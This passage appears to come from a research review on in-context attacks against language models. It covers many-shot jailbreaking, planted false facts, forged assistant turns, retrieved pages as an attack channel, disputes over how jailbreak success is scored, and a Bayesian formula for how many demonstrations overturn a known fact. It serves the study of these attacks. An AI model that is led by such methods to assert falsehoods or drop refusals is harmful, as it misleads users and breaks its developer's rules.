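# Many demonstrations, uncertain facts and refusal-evading framings as stronger in-context attacks on language models

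## What is an in-context attack, and what counts as success?

A large language model writes by predicting, fragment by fragment, what should follow the text in front of it, which is called the prompt. The prompt contains the user's question and often also instructions from the company that runs the service, documents fetched by a search, and earlier turns of the conversation. Developers train the model by adjusting billions of numerical weights, which normally stay fixed once the model is in service. So apart from chance in the sampling, the model behaves differently in two conversations only because their prompts differ. Such a change in behaviour is called in-context learning. For example, a model that reads four film reviews, each followed by the word "positive" or "negative", will usually label a fifth in the same format without further training.

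An in-context attack exploits this ability. The attacker needs no access to the weights and writes only part of the prompt, aiming to make the model state a falsehood or answer a request it would otherwise refuse. One false example or claim often fails, but the attacker can strengthen the attack by supplying many examples, choosing facts on which the model's confidence is low, or using a framing (a task, a story, a role, a cited authority) that makes correction or refusal less likely.

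Each worked example in a prompt is a demonstration, or "shot", and a "many-shot" prompt holds dozens to hundreds of them. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, write the model's answer as a draw from

p(y | u, x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ, x),

where u is the task instruction, each pair xᵢ, yᵢ is a demonstration, x is the new question and y the answer. Nothing in the expression requires the yᵢ to be true. In one of their experiments every label was wrong by a fixed rule, so that all positive reviews, say, carried the label "negative". GPT-J, an open model of six billion parameters, increasingly chose the label that the rule dictated as the demonstrations accumulated, which is imitation and not mere confusion.

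The demonstrations compete with the model's parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training and can recall without help from the prompt. Researchers test for this knowledge with closed-book questions, which come with no accompanying passage. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) asked five models the same multiple-choice questions repeatedly and kept only those that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time, which left 86 of 150. Without such a check, a model that gives a false answer after a false passage may never have known the true one. Even with the check, the passage's false claim may not be what changed the answer. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites work by Cheng and colleagues in which six models disregarded their learned answer in over 60% of cases when a passage preceded the question, whether or not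 the passage was relevant.

*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes context-memory conflict, where the prompt contradicts what the model learned, from intra-memory conflict, where the training data contained contradictory versions of a fact and left the model's answers about it unstable. For the purpose of an attack, a fact is uncertain if the model spreads its probability over several answers to a question about it before anyone tries to mislead it.

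### Two targets and two routes

Attackers target either a fact the model knows or a refusal its developer trained it to give. Anyone can check a reply about a fact against the truth outside the model. A refusal follows from a policy and is neither true nor false. OpenAI (2025) sets out one such policy in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. Under this policy, models should obey users and developers except in specific categories that call for refusal or "safe completion", meaning a reply that helps only within safe limits. A model that drops a refusal has broken its developer's rule, but one that repeats a false passage may only have done what people usually want, which is to answer from the material they supply. A high success rate against facts is therefore little evidence of how well an attack works against refusals.

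Attacks can also take two routes. In the pattern route, the prompt gives Toronto as the capital of Canada, Istanbul as the capital of Turkey and São Paulo as the capital of Brazil, then asks for the capital of Australia. These false answers to other questions are pattern demonstrations, and a model that continues the pattern will name Sydney. In the claim route, the prompt states that "Sydney is the capital of Australia", perhaps inside an encyclopaedia-style paragraph, then asks the same question. That sentence is a target claim, the falsehood that the attacker wants the model to repeat.

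The pattern offers no evidence about Australia. To produce "Sydney", the model has to infer a rule (name the largest city) and apply its stored knowledge correctly, so it can give the false answer even if it has stored Canberra as the capital. Halawi and colleagues conjecture that the model does have the right answer stored and imitates the wrong one. The target claim contains the answer, so the model only has to copy it or accept it as true. A test of the pattern route therefore measures how far imitation overrides stored knowledge, while a test of the claim route measures how far a model relies on what it is told. Experimenters can accidentally mix the two by including Australia in the list of false capitals, because the model may then copy "Sydney" from the list.

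Only the pattern route applies directly to refusals. *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (2023) proposed it as the In-Context Attack, in which the prompt shows an assistant complying with harmful requests before the attacker makes a new one. The paper also used demonstrations of refusal as a defence. Attacks on refusals have no exact counterpart to a target claim, because the attacker wants an action rather than a statement. A false assertion that the request is authorised, for instance, is part of the framing.

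The same text can affect a model differently depending on whether it appears as an assistant's earlier answers or as information in documents. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed a Gemini model eight pieces of reckless financial or sporting advice in one of these two forms, then asked unrelated questions and counted harmful or otherwise misaligned replies. The rate of such replies was higher with the earlier answers than with the documents, by 30.0 percentage points for finance and 31.6 for sport. With the documents alone, it stayed below 1%. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no such gap. The experiment measured how bad behaviour spreads to new topics, so its percentages do not apply to questions about capitals or to refusals, but it does show that "false text in the prompt" should not be treated as one kind of attack.

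### Who can write into the prompt

The obvious attacker is the user, who can supply demonstrations, claims and framings, choose the final question, and so target either facts or refusals. A user who attacks a fact mostly misleads himself, unless other people read the reply. Users have more reason to attack refusals, because in that case they want the reply itself.

An attacker who writes a web page or a shared file can reach other people. If a search feature retrieves the page, its text enters the prompt of a user who asked an honest question. Text can also enter the prompt through the output of a software tool that the model has called. The attacker does not normally choose the user's question, so a target claim is convenient for this kind of attack. Developers have considered this channel, but mainly the risk of commands hidden in it. The blog post *On OpenAI's Model Spec* quotes a rule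 from the 2024 version that quoted text, attachments and tool outputs contain untrusted data, and that the model must treat any instructions in them as information. The rule does not cover a false statement about Australia, because the statement gives no instruction and the attacker is content for the model to treat it as information.

A forged earlier turn is the least visible of these channels. Chat systems label each message with a role such as "user", "assistant" or "tool", and the application sets this label, not the model (OpenAI, 2024). Whoever assembles the list of messages, typically a developer who calls the model from a program, can therefore insert an "assistant" answer that the model never gave. An attacker can pursue both targets this way, because the forged turns can serve as demonstrations in the model's own voice. An ordinary visitor to a chat website can usually only imitate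 such a history inside their own message.

The label's effect varies between models. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, a forged history alone had little effect, with misaligned replies staying between 0% and 4.8%. When the last message also asked the model to continue in the same manner, Gemini's rate rose by roughly 45 points, whether the advice was in assistant turns or in tool results. Grok 4.1 reached 35.2% for finance with assistant turns but stayed below 2% with tool results.

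### The range of outcomes

Replies to an attack fall along a scale, from no effect to a falsehood that survives objection.

| Outcome | When the target is a fact | When the target is a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects or refuses | "The capital is Canberra; the passage is mistaken." | Declines, perhaps with an alternative |
| Copies only the format | "Canberra", in the clipped style of the demonstrations | Takes over the style of the demonstrations and supplies nothing usable |
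| Repeats the claim and names its source | "According to the passage, Sydney." | Summarises harmful text already in the prompt, as a summary |
| Plays a role | A character in a story answers "Sydney" | A character supplies the content |
| Adopts the claim silently | "The capital of Australia is Sydney." | Supplies the content as an ordinary answer |
| Keeps it when challenged | Still says Sydney after the user objects | Goes on supplying it after an objection |

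The order suits attacks on facts better than attacks on refusals. If a character in a story says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, no one is deceived, but dangerous instructions work just as well when a character recites them.

Real replies can also fit more than one row. Luo and colleagues scored whether a model completed the task separately from whether it flagged the false claim, because a reply can do both. They use the term "flagged adoption" for replies in which the model points out the conflict but follows the false document anyway. They also read 74 replies that counted as refusals and found that only nine were complete refusals with no output. In some of the others, the model corrected the key claim and drafted a revised text.

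Their term "silent adoption" covers any case in which the model follows the false document without registering a conflict, so "According to the passage, Sydney" could qualify. A narrower definition is more useful for judging attacks. It requires the model to assert the claim as its own knowledge and not say that the prompt supplied it. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, set out to train models to do this. Their scoring disqualifies a reply if the model mentions the prompt as its source anywhere, including in the reasoning it writes before answering. Checking the reasoning matters because Luo and colleagues found that Gemini and two open-weight models noted the conflict considerably more often there than in the answer the user sees.

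For the last row, Sutradhar and Roger use a push-back test. The user asks whether a statement is accurate, then objects that reliable sources contradict it, and finally says that authoritative references state the opposite and demands a correction. The model passes only if it asserts the falsehood at first and after both objections. This test still measures behaviour, since Sutradhar and Roger say a model "believes" a fact when it acts as if it did. They also warn that training a model not to mention the prompt could remove the mention but leave the belief unchanged.

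### One set of replies, several success rates

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the outcome the attacker wanted, and it depends heavily on which outcomes count. Sutradhar and Roger took Qwen3-8B, before doing any training of their own, gave it 80 false facts in its prompt and collected eight replies for each. The model went along with the false fact in 30% of the replies, but in most of those it cited the prompt as the source of the claim. If only replies that don't cite the prompt count as successes, the rate falls to 8%.

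Measured success varies more widely between scoring methods when attacks target refusals. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested attacks on three small open models with 50 harmful requests each. One attack, which translates the request into a language with little training data, succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) when any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success. A trained classifier counted 94 successes (62.7%), and a language model following the StrongREJECT scoring instructions counted four (2.7%). StrongREJECT gives a refusal zero. It rates any other reply from 1 to 5 for specificity (s) and convincingness (c), then computes (s + c − 2)/8. The study required a score above 0.5, so a reply rated 3 on both scales fails with a score of exactly 0.5.

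Vicuna, one of the models, had only translated the request back into English in 31 of the 50 final replies inspected, which explains much of the gap. Part of the gap may also come from how the three procedures chose among several candidate replies. They did this in different ways, and the study does not fully document how.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) distinguish a success criterion, which defines which replies count as undesirable, from a judge, the human or automatic and imperfect instrument that applies it. A keyword list can accurately detect the absence of refusal phrases and still be a poor judge of whether a reply gives harmful help. Chouldechova and colleagues add that researchers increasingly dispute equating safety with refusal.

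The model might have given some of the replies counted as successes even without the attack. By the StrongREJECT standard, Vicuna gave successful replies to 24% of the harmful requests in their original wording. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) therefore pairs the attack success rate with a baseline, the share of violating replies to the same requests without an attack.

### Log-odds

Percentages are also awkward for comparing attacks on different facts. Suppose that, without any attack, a model gives "Sydney" a probability of 1% and the false answer to a more obscure question 20%. The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is zero at 50%, −4.60 at 1% and −1.39 at 20%. If a false passage adds 2 to the log-odds of each false answer, the obscure one rises to +0.61, a probability of about 65%, and becomes the more likely answer. "Sydney" rises to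 −2.60, or about 7%, so the model still favors Canberra.

The push was the same size in both cases, but from different starting points. Independent pieces of evidence add up on this scale, so three pushes of 2 would raise even "Sydney" to about 80%. Demonstrations that all repeat one rule may not be independent, and then their pushes can't be added this way.

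## Why does a single false demonstration usually fail?

The arithmetic of log-odds suggests that one false statement may be too weak to change a model's answer, but only experiments can show whether single falsehoods fail in practice. No single study has settled this, so the evidence is a pattern across several. These studies tested different models, and they are even harder to compare because they counted different things as failure.

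Nearly all of these studies tested target claims, so they are only indirect evidence about a lone pattern demonstration. A lone pattern demonstration may well have even less effect, because the pattern is ambiguous. If a prompt gives Toronto as the capital of Canada and then asks about Australia, the false answer fits the rule "name the largest city" and a simple mistake about Canada equally well.

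### One false fact in the system prompt

As a baseline for their training experiments, Sutradhar and Roger gave an unmodified Qwen3-8B one false fact in a labelled slot in its system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) and asked it simple questions about that fact. The model's belief rate was 0.09. Training on synthetic documents about 10,000 other false facts raised the rate to 0.86, so a model can pass this test.

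The rate of 0.09 counts only replies that follow the false fact without citing the prompt, so the model did not necessarily correct the falsehood in the other 91%. In the separate test on 80 facts, the share of such replies was 8%, and the model cited the prompt in nearly three-quarters of the replies that followed the false fact. When a task depended on the fact indirectly, as in debugging code or estimating a quantity, the share that followed it without citing the prompt was close to zero for every category of fact. The belief rate is therefore low both because the model usually does not follow the false fact and because, when it does, it usually cites the prompt.

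A model that cites the prompt in its reply could still accept the fact and just be disclosing where it read it. To check this, Sutradhar and Roger examined the model's activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as it processes text. They used the Jacobian lens, a fitted linear map that translates a middle layer's state into the words that state makes the model more likely to output. They counted how many of the ten highest-ranked words meant something like "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese. Just after the model had read the fact, and before it saw any question, the count averaged 0.534 for false facts and 0.007 for true ones.

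The labelled slot did not cause this. For false statements from another dataset, the count was 1.46 inside the slot and 1.74 when the same statements appeared in the system prompt without it. The lens also doesn't simply react to odd content. A copy of the model that had learned one of the false facts from training documents scored 0.006 for that fact and 0.324 for falsehoods it had not learned.

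The lens is better at telling models apart than at telling facts apart. After the document training, the lens's reading for a fact had almost no relation to whether the model would defend that fact against objections (a rank correlation of +0.03). After a further round of training that rewarded the model for not citing the prompt, the correlation was −0.37. The unmodified model defended false facts too rarely to give a useful correlation. It passed the push-back test in only 2 of 320 conversations (0.6%), compared with 47% and 55% for the two trained versions.

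These results come from a small model, and Sutradhar and Roger tested none larger than 27 billion parameters. They suspect that more capable models would be harder to convince because they have stronger prior knowledge and detect conflicts more readily. Consistent with this, Qwen3.6-27B learned to act on the facts in the slot about 90% of the time, but its rate without citation stayed at or below 20%.

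Whether a model follows a false claim also depends on what the claim is and how it is presented. Models followed false facts more often when the text presented them as a narrative. In tests of how a model behaves when it thinks nobody is checking, small models often acted from the start as if they believed ordinary system prompts about their own situation. Sutradhar and Roger do not claim that the models believed these prompts, because a model that merely goes along with what it reads would behave the same way. Training has also given a model little reason to doubt a claim about its own situation, but plenty of reason to doubt that Apple was founded in 1995.

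### Prompted falsehoods against trained-in ones

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested stronger prompts. For each of 24 false facts, they had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write 20 system prompts, each meant to be as convincing as possible, and kept the most effective one. The facts ranged from plausible news events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They then compared Llama 3.3 70B under these prompts with copies of the model trained on 40,000 synthetic documents supporting the false fact.

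Without pressure, prompted and trained models behaved much alike. Both tended to use the false facts, such as that cakes bake at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F), when they wrote software or reasoned about consequences several steps away, though less so for the most blatant falsehoods. Scoring explains much of the apparent contradiction with the near-zero rates for Qwen3-8B. Slocum and colleagues' judge scored whether a reply fitted the false or the true version of the world, with no penalty for mentioning the prompt.

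The two methods separated once somebody challenged the falsehood. Slocum and colleagues tried this in three ways:

- They told the model that it had recently been trained on something false, and that it should answer from common sense and first principles.
- They showed it a text containing the falsehood and asked what was wrong with it.
- They had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the falsehood over four turns of debate.

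In debate, prompted models often abandoned the claim. The trained models mostly maintained it, and some defended it by citing supporting details from their training documents. They were weakest on egregiously false claims. For example, a model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but could still identify it as the error in a text.

Instructing the model to answer from first principles is an unfair way to compare prompting with training, because a prompted model can comply by ignoring an earlier part of its prompt, an option that a trained model doesn't have. This objection applies less to the critique and the debate, where prompted claims also did poorly.

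In another test, Slocum and colleagues explicitly told a model to pretend that the false fact was true. It scored well on ordinary questions but poorly once they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning. The persuasive prompts produced the same pattern, which suggests that the prompted models were also playing along with a premise and would drop it when asked. Repeating the falsehood within the prompt did not remove the difference. A variant with 20 earlier exchanges in the prompt, eight of which affirmed the falsehood, worked less well than the best prompt Claude wrote.

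The internal evidence is less clear here than in Qwen3-8B. Slocum and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to tell true statements from false ones. In the prompted model, these probes classified most of the planted falsehoods as true and the facts they replaced as false, so on this measure the prompt had worked. A stricter probe, trained on a smaller Llama model to find any consistent difference between planted falsehoods and genuine truths, detected most of the falsehoods. But Slocum and colleagues warn that this difference may not reflect disbelief, since the activations could differ for some incidental reason. The collapse under challenge is therefore better evidence of shallow acceptance than the probe results.

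### A false answer in the model's own history

A forged assistant turn is closer to a demonstration than a claim in a system prompt is, because the model reads the falsehood as its own earlier answer. Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Policy Divergence in Multi-Turn LLM Contamination*, tested forged turns on GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemini-3.1 Flash-Lite and GLM-4.5-Air. Each model first answered four questions about a fact, such as the sum of 1 + 1 or the capital of Japan. The experimenters then replaced its fourth answer with a confident falsehood. The user's next message attributed the falsehood to the model and asked what would follow from it, and then the user asked ten more questions.

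In this setting, called factual inversion, GPT-5.4 Mini never affirmed the falsehood. Gemini affirmed it in 0.1% of 1,100 replies and GLM in 2.5%. Four other versions of the experiment left the true answer in the history and put the falsehood into the user's next message, with a different source each time.

| How the falsehood reached the model | GPT-5.4 Mini | Gemini-3.1 Flash-Lite | GLM-4.5-Air |
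|---|---|---|---|
| Forged earlier answer | 0.0% | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| Argument credited to the model's earlier reasoning | 0.0% | 3.6% | 5.6% |
| Scientific paper cited by the user | 0.0% | 23.5% | 8.0% |
| Text styled as a verified search result | 0.0% | 68.2% | 15.8% |
| Order to treat the falsehood as true | 0.0% | 94.0% | 84.2% |

The last row measures obedience at least as much as belief, as Giovanny and colleagues acknowledge. The search-result row is harder to attribute to obedience, and it shows that Gemini resists the forged answer but can still be misled by one falsehood from a source that appears authoritative.

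The near-zero figures in the first row are based on only ten facts. The study tested each one ten times with sampling randomness turned off, so the repetitions add little independent evidence. Of GLM's 28 affirmations, 24 came from one obscure question about the longest straight line a ship could sail without touching land. Without that question, GLM's rate falls to about 0.4%. Ten facts are too few to show whether the question's obscurity or something else about it caused the difference.

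The design also made resistance easy. The model's true first answer was still in the conversation, so the model could reject the forged one by rereading the transcript, without recalling anything from training. The user's message claimed the falsehood had appeared in the "very first response", although it was in the fourth, and Giovanny and colleagues note that a model could spot the mismatch. The message also invited the model to assume the claim was accurate, and a reply that reasoned "if we accept that 1 + 1 = 1" without endorsing it counted as resistance. That rule is reasonable for measuring belief, but it means a model could develop the falsehood throughout its reply and still score zero.

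A smaller experiment suggests that the forged answer has some effect even when the reply stays correct. The service for GPT-5.4 Mini does not provide probabilities, so Giovanny and colleagues used the GPT-5.4 base model, with a shorter history and an instruction to give only the answer. The forged history lowered the probability that the model would say kilograms measure "mass" from about 92% to 73%. It barely changed the probabilities of "Tokyo", "Washington" and "H2O". For 1 + 1, the probability of "2" fell from nearly 100% to about 44%, and the model answered "1".

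It is odd that the model abandoned the most elementary fact. Discussing a similar result with Gemini, Giovanny and colleagues suggest that a model may treat such a blatant contradiction as a rule of the conversation rather than a dispute about arithmetic, but they have not tested this. The answer-only format may also have contributed, since it left the model no room to object.

### Recall against copying

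A false statement in the prompt can lower the probability of a correct answer that the model learned in training. An influential explanation is that two processes inside the network compete, one recalling the learned fact and the other copying the false answer from the prompt. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) traced this competition in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters. A typical prompt was "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", which the model could complete with "Apple" or "Google".

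A network of this type has a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention block contains several "heads", which look back at earlier words and carry information forward from them. The other part, called the MLP, processes each position separately, and earlier research had located much of the recall of facts there. Both parts add their output to a running total:

xˡ = xˡ⁻¹ + aˡ + mˡ,

where xˡ is the total after layer l, aˡ the contribution of attention and mˡ that of the MLP. After the last layer, the network converts the total into a score, or logit, for every word in its vocabulary. The false word's score minus the true word's score equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Researchers can apply the same conversion to a single block or head and estimate how far it pushes the model towards "Google" or "Apple".

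The false word scored higher than the true one in 96% of 10,000 prompts. Attention blocks contributed more to its lead than MLPs did. The most active heads all attended to the position of the false word, whichever answer they favoured. They mainly raised or lowered the score of the false answer, "Google", and did little to raise that of the true answer, "Apple". So when the true answer scored higher, it was largely because some heads suppressed copying of the false word. Ortu and colleagues substantially strengthened the true answer by increasing the attention from a few of these heads to the false word.

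A success rate of 96% is hard to reconcile with the idea that single falsehoods usually fail. The task partly explains it, because GPT-2 continues text, and the obvious way to continue a repeated sentence is to repeat its ending. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, replaced the repeated sentence with a question ("What company developed iPhone?"), and the false word's score dropped markedly. They also checked the claim that GPT-2 completed all 10,000 sentences correctly when no falsehood preceded them. It ranked the true word first in only 5,179, so in almost half the cases the falsehood did not have to override a correct answer.

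After correcting the data, Dotsinski and colleagues reproduced the main findings in GPT-2 and in Pythia 6.9B, a larger model that Ortu and colleagues had also examined. In the newer Llama 3.1 8B, the heads were much less specialised. One head contributed much of the support for the copied answer, while support for the true one was spread over several. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) also found that 62.3% of the sentences in the original data contain the correct answer in their subject. A head that appears to favour recall in those sentences may just be copying the answer from the subject. It may also suppress copying in general, in which case it would suppress a true statement as much as a false one.

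Later work still describes a competition between the prompt and memory, but a less simple one. According to *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), Li and colleagues found in 2025 that heads which favour the prompt and heads which favour memory can exchange roles when the conflict between the two changes slightly. Adjusting one head is therefore an unreliable way to steer a model. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026) places part of the competition earlier in the network. When a subject appears as text, attention to the prompt in the early layers suppresses the later MLPs that would have recalled facts about it, so the stored answer is weakened before the final comparison. On this account, the prompt often overrides recall by default, which is consistent with the subtitle of *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026), "Copying Is Easier to Induce Than Recall".

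Behavioural experiments show how strong copying can be. *From Architecture to Output* (2026) planted false facts in 31-line texts. Models built on attention repeated the falsehood in 93.5% to 100% of cases even when they knew the true answer. Across all the facts, known or not, attention models repeated the falsehood 91.1% of the time on average, compared with 52.9% for state-space models, which compress what they have read into a running summary instead of looking back at each word. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, four of five models followed a single contradicting source at least 94% of the time, even on the facts they were most certain about.

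So a model's internal mechanisms do not guarantee that a single falsehood will fail. Models tend to copy it when the task is to continue a text or answer from a passage. They resist it mainly when they have been trained for conversation, they have room to comment on the claim, and the scoring counts the comment. This is an inference from separate experiments, which differed in models, tasks and scoring all at once.

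### The outcomes a single claim reaches

A single target claim often gets a model to repeat the falsehood and attribute it to its source, or to use it as a working premise. This is enough for some attackers. Someone who plants a false figure in a document may not care that the summary says "according to the document", as long as the reader acts on the figure. Likewise, a model that writes oven software using a false baking temperature has done the damage even if it would give the correct temperature when asked. A question that takes the falsehood for granted may make such use more likely, but that is an effect of framing.

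Silent adoption is much rarer when the claim contradicts the model's existing knowledge. The best direct estimate is the 8% to 9% for Qwen3-8B, a single small model. The figures from Giovanny and colleagues are not directly comparable because they did not measure whether a reply cited its source. Models also do not always adopt a claim silently when they lack the true answer. Even after Sutradhar and Roger's training, models tended to attribute invented events to the prompt if the events were dated after their knowledge cutoff.

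Adoption that survives objections is even rarer, at 0.6% in the unmodified Qwen3-8B. Without objections, a falsehood can last longer. Across all five versions of Giovanny and colleagues' experiment, Gemini never returned to the truth within the remaining turns in 26.1% of the conversations where it adopted the falsehood, compared with 5.5% for GLM. Each model later affirmed the falsehood again in more than 80% of the conversations where it had returned to the truth.

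## How much should each further demonstration move a model?

If a single falsehood adds too little to the log-odds of a false answer, an attacker can supply more. The number needed depends on how unlikely the false answer was initially and how much each demonstration adds. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, combine both quantities in one formula, treating the prompt as evidence about what kind of text the model is reading.

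### Context as evidence

Bayes' rule states how evidence should change a probability. Take two hypotheses about a prompt: c, that its answers follow the attacker's pattern, and c′, that they don't. After the demonstrations x, the odds of c against c′ are

p(c | x) / p(c′ | x) = [p(c) / p(c′)] × [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)].

The first ratio on the right is the odds before any demonstration. The second is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the demonstrations are under each hypothesis. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the new log-odds equal the old log-odds plus the evidence, which is the log of the likelihood ratio.

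If a false answer is ten times as probable under c as under c′, one demonstration of it adds ln 10, or about 2.3, to the evidence for c over c′, and ten independent demonstrations add 23. For an ideal reader, evidence therefore grows in proportion to the number of demonstrations. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) checks this in simulations with up to 64 examples and varies how many examples distinguish between the competing tasks. When none do, the evidence stays at zero however long the prompt is.

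Real models gain less from long prompts than an ideal reader would. Anil and colleagues (2024), in *Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, found that the effect of harmful demonstrations follows a power law in their number, up to hundreds of shots. Bigelow and colleagues therefore multiply the evidence by a discount, N^(−α), which gives

log-odds = b + γN^(1−α).

- N is the number of demonstrations.
- b is the log-odds of the false answer before any demonstration. It is negative when the model favours the true answer.
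- γ (gamma) is the amount that the first demonstration adds.
- α (alpha), between 0 and 1, sets how quickly further demonstrations lose force. At 0 they all add the same amount, and close to 1 those after the first add almost nothing.

For a negative b, the false answer reaches even chances at the crossover

N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α)).

The discount comes from the shape of observed learning curves. Bigelow and colleagues assume that a model's surprisal at the nth demonstration (minus the logarithm of the probability it gave the demonstrated answer) falls towards a floor, with the excess above the floor equal to A/n^α. Summed over N demonstrations, this excess is about AN^(1−α)/(1−α), and γ replaces A/(1−α).

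This step is heuristic. In exact Bayesian updating, a demonstration's weight depends on how much better one hypothesis predicts it than the other, and that margin need not shrink just because the answer has become expected. A better reason to discount further demonstrations is that those in one prompt are rarely independent. Ten false answers about capital cities in one list, for example, probably share an author and a purpose. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) use the same formula in *Belief or Circuitry?* and interpret α as the effect of correlated observations.

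### A worked example

This example uses invented values, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, so N demonstrations add √N to the log-odds. It also assumes that only two answers compete and that every demonstration is a repeated target claim, meaning that it gives the same false answer to the target question.

| True answer at the start | b | False answer after 1 | After 16 | After 64 | Crossover N* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
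| 60% | −0.41 | 64% | 97% | >99.9% | 0.2 |
| 90% | −2.20 | 23% | 86% | 99.7% | 5 |
| 99% | −4.60 | 2.7% | 36% | 97% | 21 |
| 99.99% | −9.21 | 0.03% | 0.5% | 23% | 85 |

A crossover of 0.2 means that a single demonstration is more than enough. At the other end of the table, 99.99% certainty needs four times as many demonstrations as 99%, though the two look similar. This is because 99.99% is twice as far from zero on the log-odds scale, and with α = 0.5 the crossover grows with the square of that distance.

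The crossover point is very sensitive to α. The last two rows would cross over at about 5 and 9 demonstrations with no discount, but at about 160 and 1,600 with α = 0.7. Predicting whether a long prompt could overturn a well-known fact therefore requires a good estimate of α, which a test with one or two demonstrations cannot provide.

Such a test can also mislead because a given change in log-odds moves a probability most when that probability is near 50%. In the 99% row, the first demonstration adds 1 to the log-odds and raises the probability of the false answer by 1.7 percentage points. The twenty-first adds only 0.11 to the log-odds but raises the probability by 2.8 points. Plotted against N, the probability stays almost flat, then climbs, then levels off, so an attack that appears to do nothing after five demonstrations may be a good part of the way to succeeding.

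### What the starting point means for a pattern

In the table, b measures doubt about one fact. With pattern demonstrations, b is the log-odds, before the list begins, of a hypothesis about the whole list. For example, a list of false capitals such as Toronto and Istanbul is evidence for a hypothesis such as "the answers here are false". A model can assign 99.99% probability to Canberra being Australia's capital and still assign a fair probability to that hypothesis. We therefore can't infer b from the model's certainty about Canberra, and the table's first column does not apply.

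Certainty should, however, affect how much evidence each demonstration provides. A truthful text would hardly ever give Toronto as the capital of Canada, so a model that knows the capital should treat this answer as strong evidence that the list is false. The same demonstration provides almost no evidence if the model doesn't know the capital. On this account, false answers to well-known questions make γ larger.

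The model must also get from the pattern to a particular falsehood. Ignoring the small chance that it says "Sydney" for some other reason,

p(Sydney | x) ≈ p(pattern | x) × p(Sydney | pattern).

If the pattern is only "wrong answers", the second factor may be small, because Melbourne is wrong too. More demonstrations can bring the model's probability for the pattern close to 100% while its probability for "Sydney" stays well below that. A list that clearly names the largest city each time avoids this problem.

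### How well the formula fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, with five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. For each persona they had 1,000 questions asking whether the model would make a given statement. The persona's answer is "Yes" to half and "No" to the rest. Each prompt contained 0 to 128 earlier exchanges in which the assistant answered as the persona would, followed by a new question. For each number of demonstrations, the researchers averaged the probability of the persona's answer over 100 random prompts.

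They also steered the model by adding a fixed vector to its activations as it ran, pointing from ordinary answers towards the persona's. In the full formula, steering of strength m adds a·m to the log-odds regardless of the number of demonstrations, as if b had changed. This roughly held at moderate strengths, where steering towards the persona reduced the number of demonstrations needed and steering away from it increased the number. At higher strengths the formula failed, and the model stayed close to 50% even after long prompts.

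The formula has four numbers to fit for each persona (a, b, γ and α), and its predictions for held-out data correlated with the model's averages at r = 0.98. However, Bigelow and colleagues held out only steering strengths and fitted the formula to every number of demonstrations at the other strengths, so the result does not show that the formula can predict the effect of a hundred demonstrations from the first five. A high correlation is also fairly easy to reach when all the curves rise from near 0 to near 1. The predicted crossovers are a harder test, and they correlated with the observed ones at 0.97 for Llama and Gemma-2-9B and 0.91 for Qwen-2.5-7B.

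The fit was as good for a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B (0.98), which took on the personas after only a few demonstrations. It was still good on a task that used three permuted sentiment labels instead of yes/no personas (0.96), which needed many more demonstrations. It fell to 0.87 for traits the model already leaned towards, such as an interest in science. But none of the persona questions has a true answer, so the fitted values of b, γ and α cannot be carried over to a fact like the capital of Australia.

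The formula also describes averages better than individual prompts, as Bigelow and colleagues note. If each prompt switched the model abruptly from its own answer to the persona's, but at a different point for each prompt, the average over 100 prompts would still climb smoothly. The S-shaped curve therefore does not show that the probability rises gradually within any one conversation, and N* is a poor guide to when a particular attack will succeed.

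A constant γ is another simplification. *Stories in Space* (2026), which tracked how models' beliefs change as they read free text, found that how fast evidence accumulates varies enormously with the text. One value of γ may suit a list of near-identical exchanges, but probably not a prompt that mixes a news story, a quiz and a forged conversation.

The formula also has no term for the order of the demonstrations. If examples are interchangeable, Bayes' rule gives the same result in any order, a property called exchangeability. Bayes' rule also implies that the current prediction should equal the average of later ones, because any change that can be foreseen should be made now. *Position: agentic AI orchestration should be Bayes-consistent* (2026) cites tests from 2024 in which language models violated both conditions. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found that models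 generally violate Bayes' rule when they update their beliefs in context. The formula can still describe average curves well, but a good fit is weak evidence that a model is weighing hypotheses as the derivation assumes.

### Other curves through the same points

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, kept the ideal reader and left out the discount. Their law, rearranged, gives the probability of the demonstrated kind of answer after n demonstrations as

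p(n) = wP⁺ + (1 − w)P⁻, where ln[w/(1 − w)] = ln(ρ⁺/ρ⁻) + Kn ln(P⁺/P⁻).

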